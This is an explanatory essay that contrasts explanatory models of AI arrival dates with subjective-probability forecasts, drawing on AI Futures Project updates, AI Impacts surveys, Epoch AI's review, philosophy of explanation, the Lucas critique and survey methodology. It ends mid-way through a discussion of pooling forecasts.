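# Telling explanatory models of AI timelines from subjective-probability forecasts

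## Two ways to put a date on advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will match or exceed people at some broad class of work. Researchers, companies and governments plan around these forecasts, and the published dates run from 2027 to beyond the end of the century. Some analysts calculate a date from equations for the growth of computing power, software or research effort, while others ask people how likely each date is. Many well-known analyses combine the two methods, so readers need to know which part of an analysis produced a date to judge how far to trust it.

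### Timelines as distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated level of capability. If T is the unknown year of arrival, F(t) is the probability that T is no later than year t. F never falls as t increases. A forecaster can use F to give the probability of arrival by a chosen year ("30% by 2030") or the year by which arrival reaches a chosen probability. The year in which F reaches 50% is the median, and the years in which it reaches 10% and 90% are the 10th and 90th percentiles. F need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the capability might never arrive.

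Headlines report a forecast's median, which leaves out much of the forecast. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave percentiles for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The 10th percentiles lie within five months of one another, while the 90th percentiles span about forty years, so the forecasters nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive but disagree about how long it could take if it does not come soon.

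In distributions like Lifland's, with an early peak and a long tail, the median also falls later than the mode, the single most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took the title for a central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Each later year was less likely than 2027, but the later years together held more than half of the probability.

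When a forecaster says "30% by 2030", the 30% is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. Nobody can calculate it by counting cases, since advanced AI arrives once or not at all. Someone who means 30% should accept a bet on arrival by 2030 that pays better than 7 to 3 and refuse one that pays worse. If that person gives many events a 30% chance, about three in ten should happen. Forecasters call this calibration. Few questions about advanced AI have come due so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

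Most timelines also depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. The August percentiles above assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who thinks a deliberate slowdown is quite possible would have a later real-world timeline than the one on the chart.

### Dates for different targets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the usual targets. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, the news site Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3%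 of respondents thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years.

Forecasters define transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its date therefore depends on how people adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do.

In a long-running series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts asks when AI will reach two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full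 automation by 2116.

That gap of 69 years is odd. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some delay, but the definition covers only machines that *could be built*. Taken literally, a machine that beats people at every task could automate every occupation, so the second date should not come after the first. The wording of the question therefore changes the answer even where the meaning barely changes, which makes a date hard to interpret without the exact question.

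The AI Futures Project uses narrower targets, which it defines by what a company would do. Besides the automated coder, it uses the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A more advanced target is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

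If reaching target A implies having reached target B, then by definition the probability of A by any given year cannot exceed the probability of B by that year. Any further comparison requires an assumption about the time between the two. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, while he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about a year later. The gap between his automated coder date and another person's AGI date would partly reflect the time between those two targets. Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

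### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Many of the calculated timelines rest on a few quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training an AI model. It grows when developers spend more money and when each dollar buys more operations. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods of training, which lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two:

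effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The gain is the number of operations that the methods of some base year need, divided by the number that today's methods need. A developer who doubles the compute and halves the operations needed has four times the effective compute.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year. If the target capability needs 100,000 times the effective compute available at the end of 2026, five years of growth are enough, and the forecast date is the end of 2031. In general, the wait in years is log(R) / log(g), where R is the required multiple of present effective compute and g is the yearly growth factor.

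An analyst who is unsure of R and g can repeatedly draw values for both from plausible ranges and compute a date from each pair. The share of dates that fall before a given year is the model's probability that advanced AI arrives by the start of that year. On a chart, the resulting distribution looks the same as one that a person has stated directly.

### Epoch's division and where it fails

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed ten influential timelines and sorted them into two groups. "Model-based" timelines are the output of an explicit model, while "judgment-based" timelines are predictions that individuals or groups make without one. Epoch AI says the groups roughly correspond to "prior-forming" and "posterior-forming" predictions. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what one believes before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what one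 believes afterwards. On this reading, a model supplies a reasoned starting point, which a person then adjusts for whatever the model leaves out to reach an all-things-considered forecast.

The model-based medians in the review ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, while all five judgment-based medians fell between 2039 and 2060. The earliest model-based median came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the computation in brains and in evolution to estimate how much AI needs. The latest came from a model that extends the historical count of research insights. Epoch AI inferred that the forecasters who relied on judgment were using information or reasoning that none of the explicit models contained.

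The division is a useful first sorting, but "model-based" covers calculations with little in common. One of the five models estimates how many times the world economy doubled between past changes in the mode of production, such as industrialization, and uses that to estimate when the next change is due. Its equations are explicit but include nothing about how AI systems are built. The biological anchors model, by contrast, includes computing costs, spending and algorithms, so its date moves when one of them changes. Epoch AI labeled some models "inside-view" because they use detailed data on inputs, and others "outside-view" because they use broad base rates. These labels capture part of the difference, but both kinds of model still went into a single average.

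A model that specifies a mechanism can still depend on guesswork. Another of the five models dates whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer. Emulation requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, sufficiently fine brain scans and enough neuroscience, and the model's date is when the last of these four arrives. This causal structure is sensible, but the dates for the components came partly from what Epoch AI calls the author's "very subjective probability distributions", and the result is very sensitive to some of them. The median of 2064 therefore depends a good deal on one person's opinion.

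The forecasts in the judgment column, in turn, depend partly on models. The column includes Cotra's personal median of 2040, which she derived from her own biological anchors model with changed inputs. It also includes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, whose timeline had recently become much shorter. Epoch AI attributes much of that change to a move from outside-view models to inside-view ones. When such a forecast agrees with a model, it is weak confirmation, because the forecasters had read the model.

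A more recent calculation by Lifland and colleagues mixes the two kinds. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's three inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so a start in August 2026 gives May 2028. Anyone can repeat this arithmetic, but the inputs depend partly on judgment. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had a study by the research group METR that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, and a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, but he chose five partly out of deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. With 3.6 months, the same formula gives November 2027.

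It helps to separate what the equations represent from where the numbers come from. An *elicited forecast* is a set of probabilities that people state directly. An *extrapolation*, such as the uplift formula, continues a trend or base rate by explicit calculation without representing its cause. An *explanatory model* has equations that represent causes of AI progress, so changing a cause changes the predicted date. Both extrapolations and explanatory models may contain *judged parameters*, which are numbers that someone has set by opinion for lack of an adequate measurement.

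### Headline dates in late 2026

The survey figures in the table come from the fourth AI Impacts survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. "Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions and experiments. The AI Futures Model is a simulation in which AI speeds up AI research.

| Source and month | How the date arises | Target | Median |
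|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio: answers December 2024, published September 2026 | Elicited | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Same survey | Elicited | All occupations automatable | 2098 |
| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | Elicited and pooled | AGI by the site's criteria | About 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | All-things-considered | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027; Halstead January 2029; Lifland January 2030 |
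| Same, Kokotajlo's inputs | Extrapolation of coding uplift | Automated coder | May 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All-things-considered | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Same | Extrapolation of research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Same | Extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Superhuman AI Researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Same | AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 |

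When a forecast was made matters almost as much as what it predicts. The survey answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that it had moved to mid-2028 by April, and by August it was November 2027.

The November dates followed a METR report estimating that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Other commentators drew later dates from the same month's news. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the probability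 of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume.

### The same median, a different answer

A government considering limits on chip exports wants to know how they would affect the date of advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance has little basis for judging whether a given action would change that chance. To illustrate this with the earlier round numbers, suppose four analyses all give the end of 2031, and the yearly growth of training compute then falls from fourfold to twofold.

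In one model, algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year even when chip growth slows. Effective compute then grows fivefold a year, so the required 100,000-fold increase takes 7.2 years and the date moves to early 2034. In a second model, researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress also slows, say to twofold a year. Effective compute then grows fourfold a year, and the date moves to the spring of 2035. The third analysis extrapolates test scores by calendar year and doesn't include chips, so its date stays at 2031. The fourth is a survey, and its organisers would have to ask a new question to get a revised date.

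A policy-maker could ask forecasters when AGI will arrive if chips are scarce in 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains why the answer may mislead. A conditional forecast reflects what tends to accompany an event, but a policy-maker needs to know what the event would cause. Chips might be scarce in 2028 because AI had become so capable that every company wanted more chips. A careful forecaster would therefore give an earlier date if told of a shortage, even if export limits would delay AGI. A model that includes chip supply as a cause can separate what a shortage indicates about AI progress from how it affects that progress, provided that the model's equations have the causes right.

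## What makes a quantitative analysis explanatory

An equation can produce a date without representing any cause, as the calendar-year extrapolation of test scores did in the chip export example. Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed criteria for telling such a calculation from a causal one over several decades, mostly while studying other subjects, such as cell biology and inflation.

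### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

The most influential account of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century was the deductive-nomological model, whose best-known advocate was the philosopher Carl Hempel. According to Woodward's *Explanation*, its basic idea is that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the facts of the case. On this account, explaining and predicting are nearly the same, because someone who knew the law and the facts beforehand could have predicted the event by the same deduction.

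Some deductions predict an outcome well without identifying its cause. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, so a forecaster can infer the storm from the reading, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation must also answer a range of "what if" questions by showing how the outcome would have differed under different starting conditions.

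To answer such a question, we imagine an intervention, which Hitchcock and Woodward define as a change to the explanatory variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Controlled experiments are designed to come close to this ideal, but government policies often aren't. Suppose a government restricts chip exports and, in the same month, bans the largest training runs. If AI progress then slows, we can't infer the effect of chips from the slowdown, because the ban would have slowed progress even with plenty of chips.

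For Woodward (2000), a relation is explanatory if it correctly describes what would happen under an intervention, even one that nobody can carry out. This matters for AI timelines because nobody can rerun the 2020s with half as many chips. Woodward also requires the relation to be *invariant*, meaning that it connects changes in one thing to changes in another and continues to hold when someone intervenes.

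Invariance comes in degrees. A relation between computing power and AI progress might hold if chip supply grew half as fast, but fail if supply collapsed and the leading companies went bankrupt. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* finds persuasive Woodward's argument that the explanatory value of a system of equations depends on how invariant its relations are. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the 2003 book that sets out his full theory, also titled *Making Things Happen*, Woodward holds that the possibility of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation.

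### Mechanisms and black boxes

A relation can pass Woodward's test even if nobody knows how it works. If a tenfold increase in training compute reliably raised a test score by eight points, no matter who trained the model, we could use that relation to answer a "what if" question about compute, but it would not show why the score rises.

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) also expect an explanation to show why one stage leads to the next. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the electrical charge of the second cell. In a diagram of the process as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity such as diffusing or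 binding. If nobody can name the activity, the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its inputs, outputs and changes of state.

They call a description with such gaps a *sketch*, and the gaps black boxes. A *schema* is also abstract, but researchers can fill it in with known parts and activities. By this standard, a calculation that goes directly from effective compute to human-level AI is a sketch, because it includes no activity by which extra operations turn into, say, skill at planning experiments.

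Machamer and colleagues limit their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology, and their account doesn't provide a test for other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers of this school have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Woodward's test is easier to apply to forecasting, because a reader can change a variable and see whether the forecast date changes. Examining mechanisms is most useful after that, to find the step that nobody understands.

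An explanation can fill in every step and still be false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA puts the amino acids of a protein in order using holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases. Each amino acid would fall into the hole that fits it and then bond with its neighbours. The proposal explained each step of the ordering and agreed with the evidence of the time. Researchers then found that the RNA in ribosomes, which was most of a cell's RNA, hardly differed between species with very different DNA. Such similar molecules were unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to produce such different proteins. The ordering turned out to depend on chemical bonding between two other kinds of RNA.

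Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible and still be wrong. They distinguish descriptions of how something possibly, plausibly or actually works. Even if each of its steps looks sensible, a detailed simulation of AI progress may show only how advanced AI could possibly arrive by 2028.

### Whether a good predictor needs to explain

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) argues that statisticians should distinguish explanation from prediction, which Hempel and Oppenheim equated in 1948. She defines explanatory modeling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modeling as using a model or algorithm to predict new observations. The two goals may require different models, even with the same data.

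Her argument starts from a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

A model's expected squared prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and estimation variance. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict, bias is the error from using the wrong equation, and estimation variance is the error from estimating the equation's parameters with limited data. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while one who wants to predict tries to minimise the sum. Suppose the correct equation has a bias of 0 but a variance of 9, because it has many parameters to estimate, and a simpler, incorrect equation has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. The incorrect equation predicts better because it adds only 2² + 1 = 5 to the noise, while the correct one adds 9. AI forecasters have few years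 of data, so a trend line with two parameters could predict better than a correct causal model with thirty.

One of Shmueli's examples is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings at least 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. An AT&T team that later shared the prize tried adding information about each film, such as its actors and director. That information can explain some of what viewers like, but it didn't improve the team's well-tuned models. Knowing which films people had chosen to rate did improve them, regardless of the ratings they gave.

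An explanation may also be useless for prediction. Shmueli gives the example of an equation that relates today's airfares to today's oil price. The equation may describe the effect of oil correctly, but an analyst also needs next year's oil price to forecast next year's fares. Similarly, an equation for how computing power affects AI's arrival date produces a date only after someone has forecast computing power. Extrapolation doesn't require this additional forecast, and Shmueli considers it suitable for prediction and description but not for causal explanation.

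Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, was more critical of explanatory models. He described two cultures among statisticians. Most, 98% by his estimate, assumed that a particular kind of random process had generated the data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions from them. The rest treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well. Breiman objected that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism. They apply to nature only as far as the model resembles nature, and the usual checks reveal little about how close the resemblance is. When he simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled departure from straight-line relations, standard tests did not reject the straight-line model until the departure was extreme. Two statisticians could therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the tests, and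 reach different conclusions about the cause.

As a consultant, Breiman tested his models on data he had not used to build them. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he helped build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to detect chlorine in chemical compounds. The tree was built with 25,000 compounds and was right 95% of the time on another 5,000. To predict smog in Los Angeles, he built equations from five years of weather data and tested them on two more years. The equations raised too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure.

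Shmueli and Breiman agree that a model can predict well without explaining, but they differ over what good prediction shows about a mechanism. Breiman treats accuracy on new data as the most obvious measure of how closely a model imitates nature, whereas Shmueli insists on assessing predictive and explanatory power separately. Her error formula supports her, since it shows that an incorrect equation can predict more accurately than the correct one. But Breiman's view is a serious objection to a timeline model that has a persuasive mechanism and no record of successful predictions. Shmueli, too, expects an explanatory model to predict with some accuracy.

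### Relations that fail when policy changes

Economists met a related problem when governments began to use forecasting models to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas granted that the large models of the American economy forecast the near future well, but argued that this success was "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". To evaluate a policy, economists changed the policy variable and kept every other number in the model fixed. But those numbers summarised how people make decisions, which changes when people expect a different policy.

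His best-known example concerns the link between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, sellers observe their own price but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether buyers want more of their product or everything has become dearer, so they produce somewhat more. In simplified form:

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation because it has averaged 2% for years. In a year of 4% inflation, output is then 1% above trend, but this gain disappears once people expect 4%, because actual and expected inflation are then equal. An economist who plots past output against inflation finds a dependable line and may wrongly infer that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend. k can also change, because sellers who have lived through volatile inflation are more likely to attribute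 a price rise to inflation and so increase output less in response.

The forecasters of the time kept their short-term forecasts accurate partly by adjusting the constants in their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction. But they still couldn't use the adjusted equations to work out what a new policy would do in the long run.

AI timelines contain numbers of the same sort. The past growth of training compute reflects what companies and investors expected AI to earn. A tax on chips would slow that growth, but it might also lead companies to move researchers from building larger systems to finding better algorithms. If a government announced a future limit on training runs, companies might hurry to finish their largest runs before it took effect. An analyst who changes only the growth of compute in a model misses both reactions.

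Lucas argued that if a government follows a rule that people know and understand, economists may be able to estimate from past data how behaviour varies with the rule, and so forecast a policy's effects. By the same reasoning, a published schedule of chip limits should be easier to analyse than a series of unexpected ones.

Many of Lucas's followers looked for parameters that no policy could affect, and built models on tastes, technology and resources alone. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, calls it "mind-boggling" that they consider such models immune to Lucas's objection. The economists Marcellino and Salmon observed that some of their colleagues accept the objection almost without question, while many ignore it. Calling a parameter structural is therefore no evidence that it would stay fixed. A reader has to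 judge whether each parameter would stay fixed under the particular change a government or company is considering.

### Six questions for a timeline analysis

Six questions follow from these accounts, and a reader can put them to any timeline analysis.

1. *Can one define the variables without mentioning the arrival date?* Suppose an analyst estimates that AI is 60% of the way to AGI and gains 8 percentage points a year. The other 40 points then take five years. If the 60% came from a feeling that AGI is near, the division merely returns that feeling in different units. Training compute passes this test, because anyone can count operations without a view on when AGI will arrive.

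2. *Do the equations give a new date when one variable changes?* This is Woodward's requirement. The only variable in a calendar-year trend is the year, and nobody can intervene on that. If the equations do include something that people could change, Lucas's objection applies: the same change may alter the other numbers.

3. *Did each number come from measurement, fitting, borrowing or judgment?* A measured number comes from a count or record of the thing itself. To fit a number, an analyst adjusts it until the equations match past data. A borrowed number comes from another study or field, such as neuroscience, and the reader has to go there to see whether it began as a measurement or a guess. A judged number is someone's opinion. One figure can have several origins, as Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift did.

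4. *Which results does the structure rule out?* Some models have so many adjustable numbers that they can produce any date and any response to a policy. Agreement with the evidence then means little. Shmueli notes that a predictive model either predicts accurately or doesn't, while explanatory models are harder to contradict. The builder of one should be able to name an observation that would show the equations to be wrong.

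5. *Does the analysis predict anything observable before the arrival date?* A planner can't wait for AGI in order to test a forecast of AGI. Next year's training compute, or the tasks that a system of a given size can do, would provide an earlier test. Machamer and colleagues describe how scientists use a failed prediction to look for the faulty part of a mechanism. If a model predicts several intermediate steps, its builder can search in the same way.

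6. *Does the analysis reproduce data that its builders did not use?* Models usually look more accurate on the data that shaped them than on new data. An analyst can fit the equations to the years up to 2022 and compare the results with 2023 to 2026. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because a builder who knows what happened in those years may have chosen the equations accordingly.

### Two analyses that both give five years

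Analysis A is one person's probability distribution for the arrival of AGI, with a median five years from now. Analysis B uses an equation:

T = (R − E)/g

T is the wait in years. R is the effective compute that AGI requires and E is the effective compute available today, both in powers of ten, so R = 33 means 10³³ operations. Developers add g powers of ten each year. With R = 33, E = 27 and g = 1.2, T = (33 − 27)/1.2 = 5 years. This is the earlier effective-compute calculation, except that R is now a level instead of a multiple of today's level. Suppose the analyst takes E from records of hardware and software, fits g to past growth, and sets R by judgment.

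| Question | Analysis A | Analysis B |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that one can define without the date? | None | E and g; also R, if the estimate has independent grounds |
| A new date when a variable changes? | Only if someone asks the person again | Yes, for R, E or g |
| Source of the numbers | Judgment | Measurement for E, fitting for g, judgment for R |
| Results that the structure rules out | None | Slower growth with no delay, while R is above E |
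| Predictions before arrival | Only if the person adds some | E reaches 28.2 after one year |
| Data for a test | The person's earlier forecasts, if any | Withheld years of growth, for g only |

If g is halved to 0.6, analysis B gives 6/0.6 = 10 years, while analysis A gives no answer until someone asks the person again. Analysis B can also handle other changes. With g at its original 1.2, a discovery that made algorithms ten times as efficient overnight would raise E to 28 and bring AGI forward by ten months. If growth halved for two years and then recovered, developers would add 1.2 powers of ten in those two years and need four more years for the remaining 4.8, so AGI would arrive after six years.

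The person behind analysis A might still give the better answer. Someone who knows the industry may expect companies to find a way around a chip shortage within two years and answer "about six years" without doing any arithmetic. Analysis B gives six years only if the analyst thinks to include that recovery. But its equation lets others see which assumption produced each answer and replace it with their own.

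The weakness of analysis B is R, because nobody has built AGI and so nobody has measured how much effective compute it needs. An analyst who already favours a date can rearrange the equation as R = E + gT and choose the R that produces that date. An R of 29.4 puts AGI two years away, 39 gives ten years, and 51 gives twenty. Even an honest analyst may try R = 51, find twenty years implausible, look for reasons to lower R, and stop at 33 because five years seems about right. The five-year date then rests on the same opinion as analysis A, even though E and g are well measured.

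The structure of analysis B makes T proportional to 1/g, so halving growth doubles the wait even if the guess for R is wrong. The length of the delay in years does depend on R. Halving growth adds two years if AGI was two years away and twenty if it was twenty years away.

### Degrees of explanation

Analysis B treats growth as a single number, so it can't help a government that wants to restrict chips but not software research. An analyst could split g into growth from training compute and growth from better algorithms, as in the chip export example. Splitting the growth of compute into spending and the price of chips would let the analyst answer more questions, and published models of AGI's computing needs break growth down several steps further.

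Every such split makes the analysis more explanatory, because it shows part of the mechanism that was hidden and adds something people could intervene on. It also requires another number. If that number is a guess, the predicted date becomes no more reliable. Even a number estimated from data adds to the estimation variance in Shmueli's formula. A forecaster who only wants an accurate date may therefore do better with fewer causes, while a government choosing between policies needs the causes that its policies would affect.

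Being explanatory is thus a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the path from causes to arrival the equations cover, and on how much could change before those equations stopped holding. A reader has to judge this structure separately from the source of the numbers. An extrapolation of test scores may use only measured data and still contain nothing that a government could change. The whole brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review is the reverse case. Structure and numbers can also support different uses of the same analysis. Someone who distrusts R = 33 can still use analysis B to estimate that halved growth would double the wait, if nothing else changes, but needs other evidence for how long the wait is.

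## How subjective-probability forecasts are produced

Analysis A was one person's opinion, but most published elicited forecasts combine many people's opinions, and the organisers make choices that can move the date by decades. These choices are easiest to see in the AI Impacts surveys, because the organisers published their questions and the anonymised answers as well as the results.

### Choosing whom to ask

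For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total. It offered payment to one random group of 1,003 and none to another, compared the response rates, and then decided to offer everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

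A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to reply or refuse. The organisers also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as the average author to respond, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

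For the survey published in September 2026, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of authors from the same six venues. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies, or 10%, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think that staff of the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues.

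Forecasts can depend heavily on who is surveyed. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an earlier survey of the American public that used the same pooling method as the first AI Impacts survey and produced a 50% chance by 2026. It also cites a study by Walsh in which the median AI expert gave 2061 and the median non-expert, a reader of a news article about AI, gave 2039. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that even AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

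### Wording the question

In both of the survey's main questions, the organisers tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They tested their questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant. Even so, the odd gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour has appeared in every survey. It was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years in the newest survey.

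The surrounding questions differ more than the definitions do. People asked about high-level machine intelligence were first told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first estimated when four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The organisers mention question order as one possible cause of the gap, but they don't know what explains it.

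The survey also asked for probabilities in two ways. A random half of the respondents got the *fixed-probabilities* version and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the *fixed-years* version and estimated the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled distribution F would give points on the same curve in either version. Because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should also have agreed on average.

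Forecasts differed depending on whether the survey gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, or gave them years and asked for probabilities. The pooled 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the same disagreement. The median answer was 20 years when the survey asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when it asked for the chance within 20 years.

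### How firmly respondents hold these beliefs

Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no distribution in mind before they opened the survey and made up an answer from cues in the question. A list of years that ends at 40 suggests a different time scale from a request for the date by which the probability reaches 90%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

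The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating each answer at a constant rate gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about high-level machine intelligence and 93 years from the one about full automation.

The published chart can hide this instability because the shaded band around the average curve is narrow. The band shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers, which is very little in a survey of thousands. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

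Changes between surveys are better evidence than any single date, because the questions stayed almost identical. In 2022 the pooled forecast put high-level machine intelligence 37 years away. A year later even the fixed-years group, which gives the later dates, put it 34 years away, so framing can't account for the whole shift. The organisers had added four publication venues in between, but respondents from those venues answered similarly to the rest. The forecast wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024, which implies a date of 2042. That date is only a rough guide, but researchers clearly came to expect advanced AI much sooner.

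Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that trustworthy quantitative models are better than surveys where they exist. But governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

### Fitting a curve to each answer

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To combine people who answered about different years, the organisers need a complete curve for each person. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, and chose the curve that minimised

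(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each p is a stated probability and F(t) is the height of the curve at that time. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points.

Some of the fitted curves badly misrepresent the respondent's answer. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve reached 99.98% at that point, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. When he used more flexible curves that pass through every point, the pooled result hardly changed. The poor fits therefore have little effect on the headline date, but they are a good reason not to quote a single respondent's fitted curve.

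### Pooling the curves

The choice of pooling rule matters more. Suppose three people give a 1%, a 10% and a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. Their mean is

(1% + 10% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 24%

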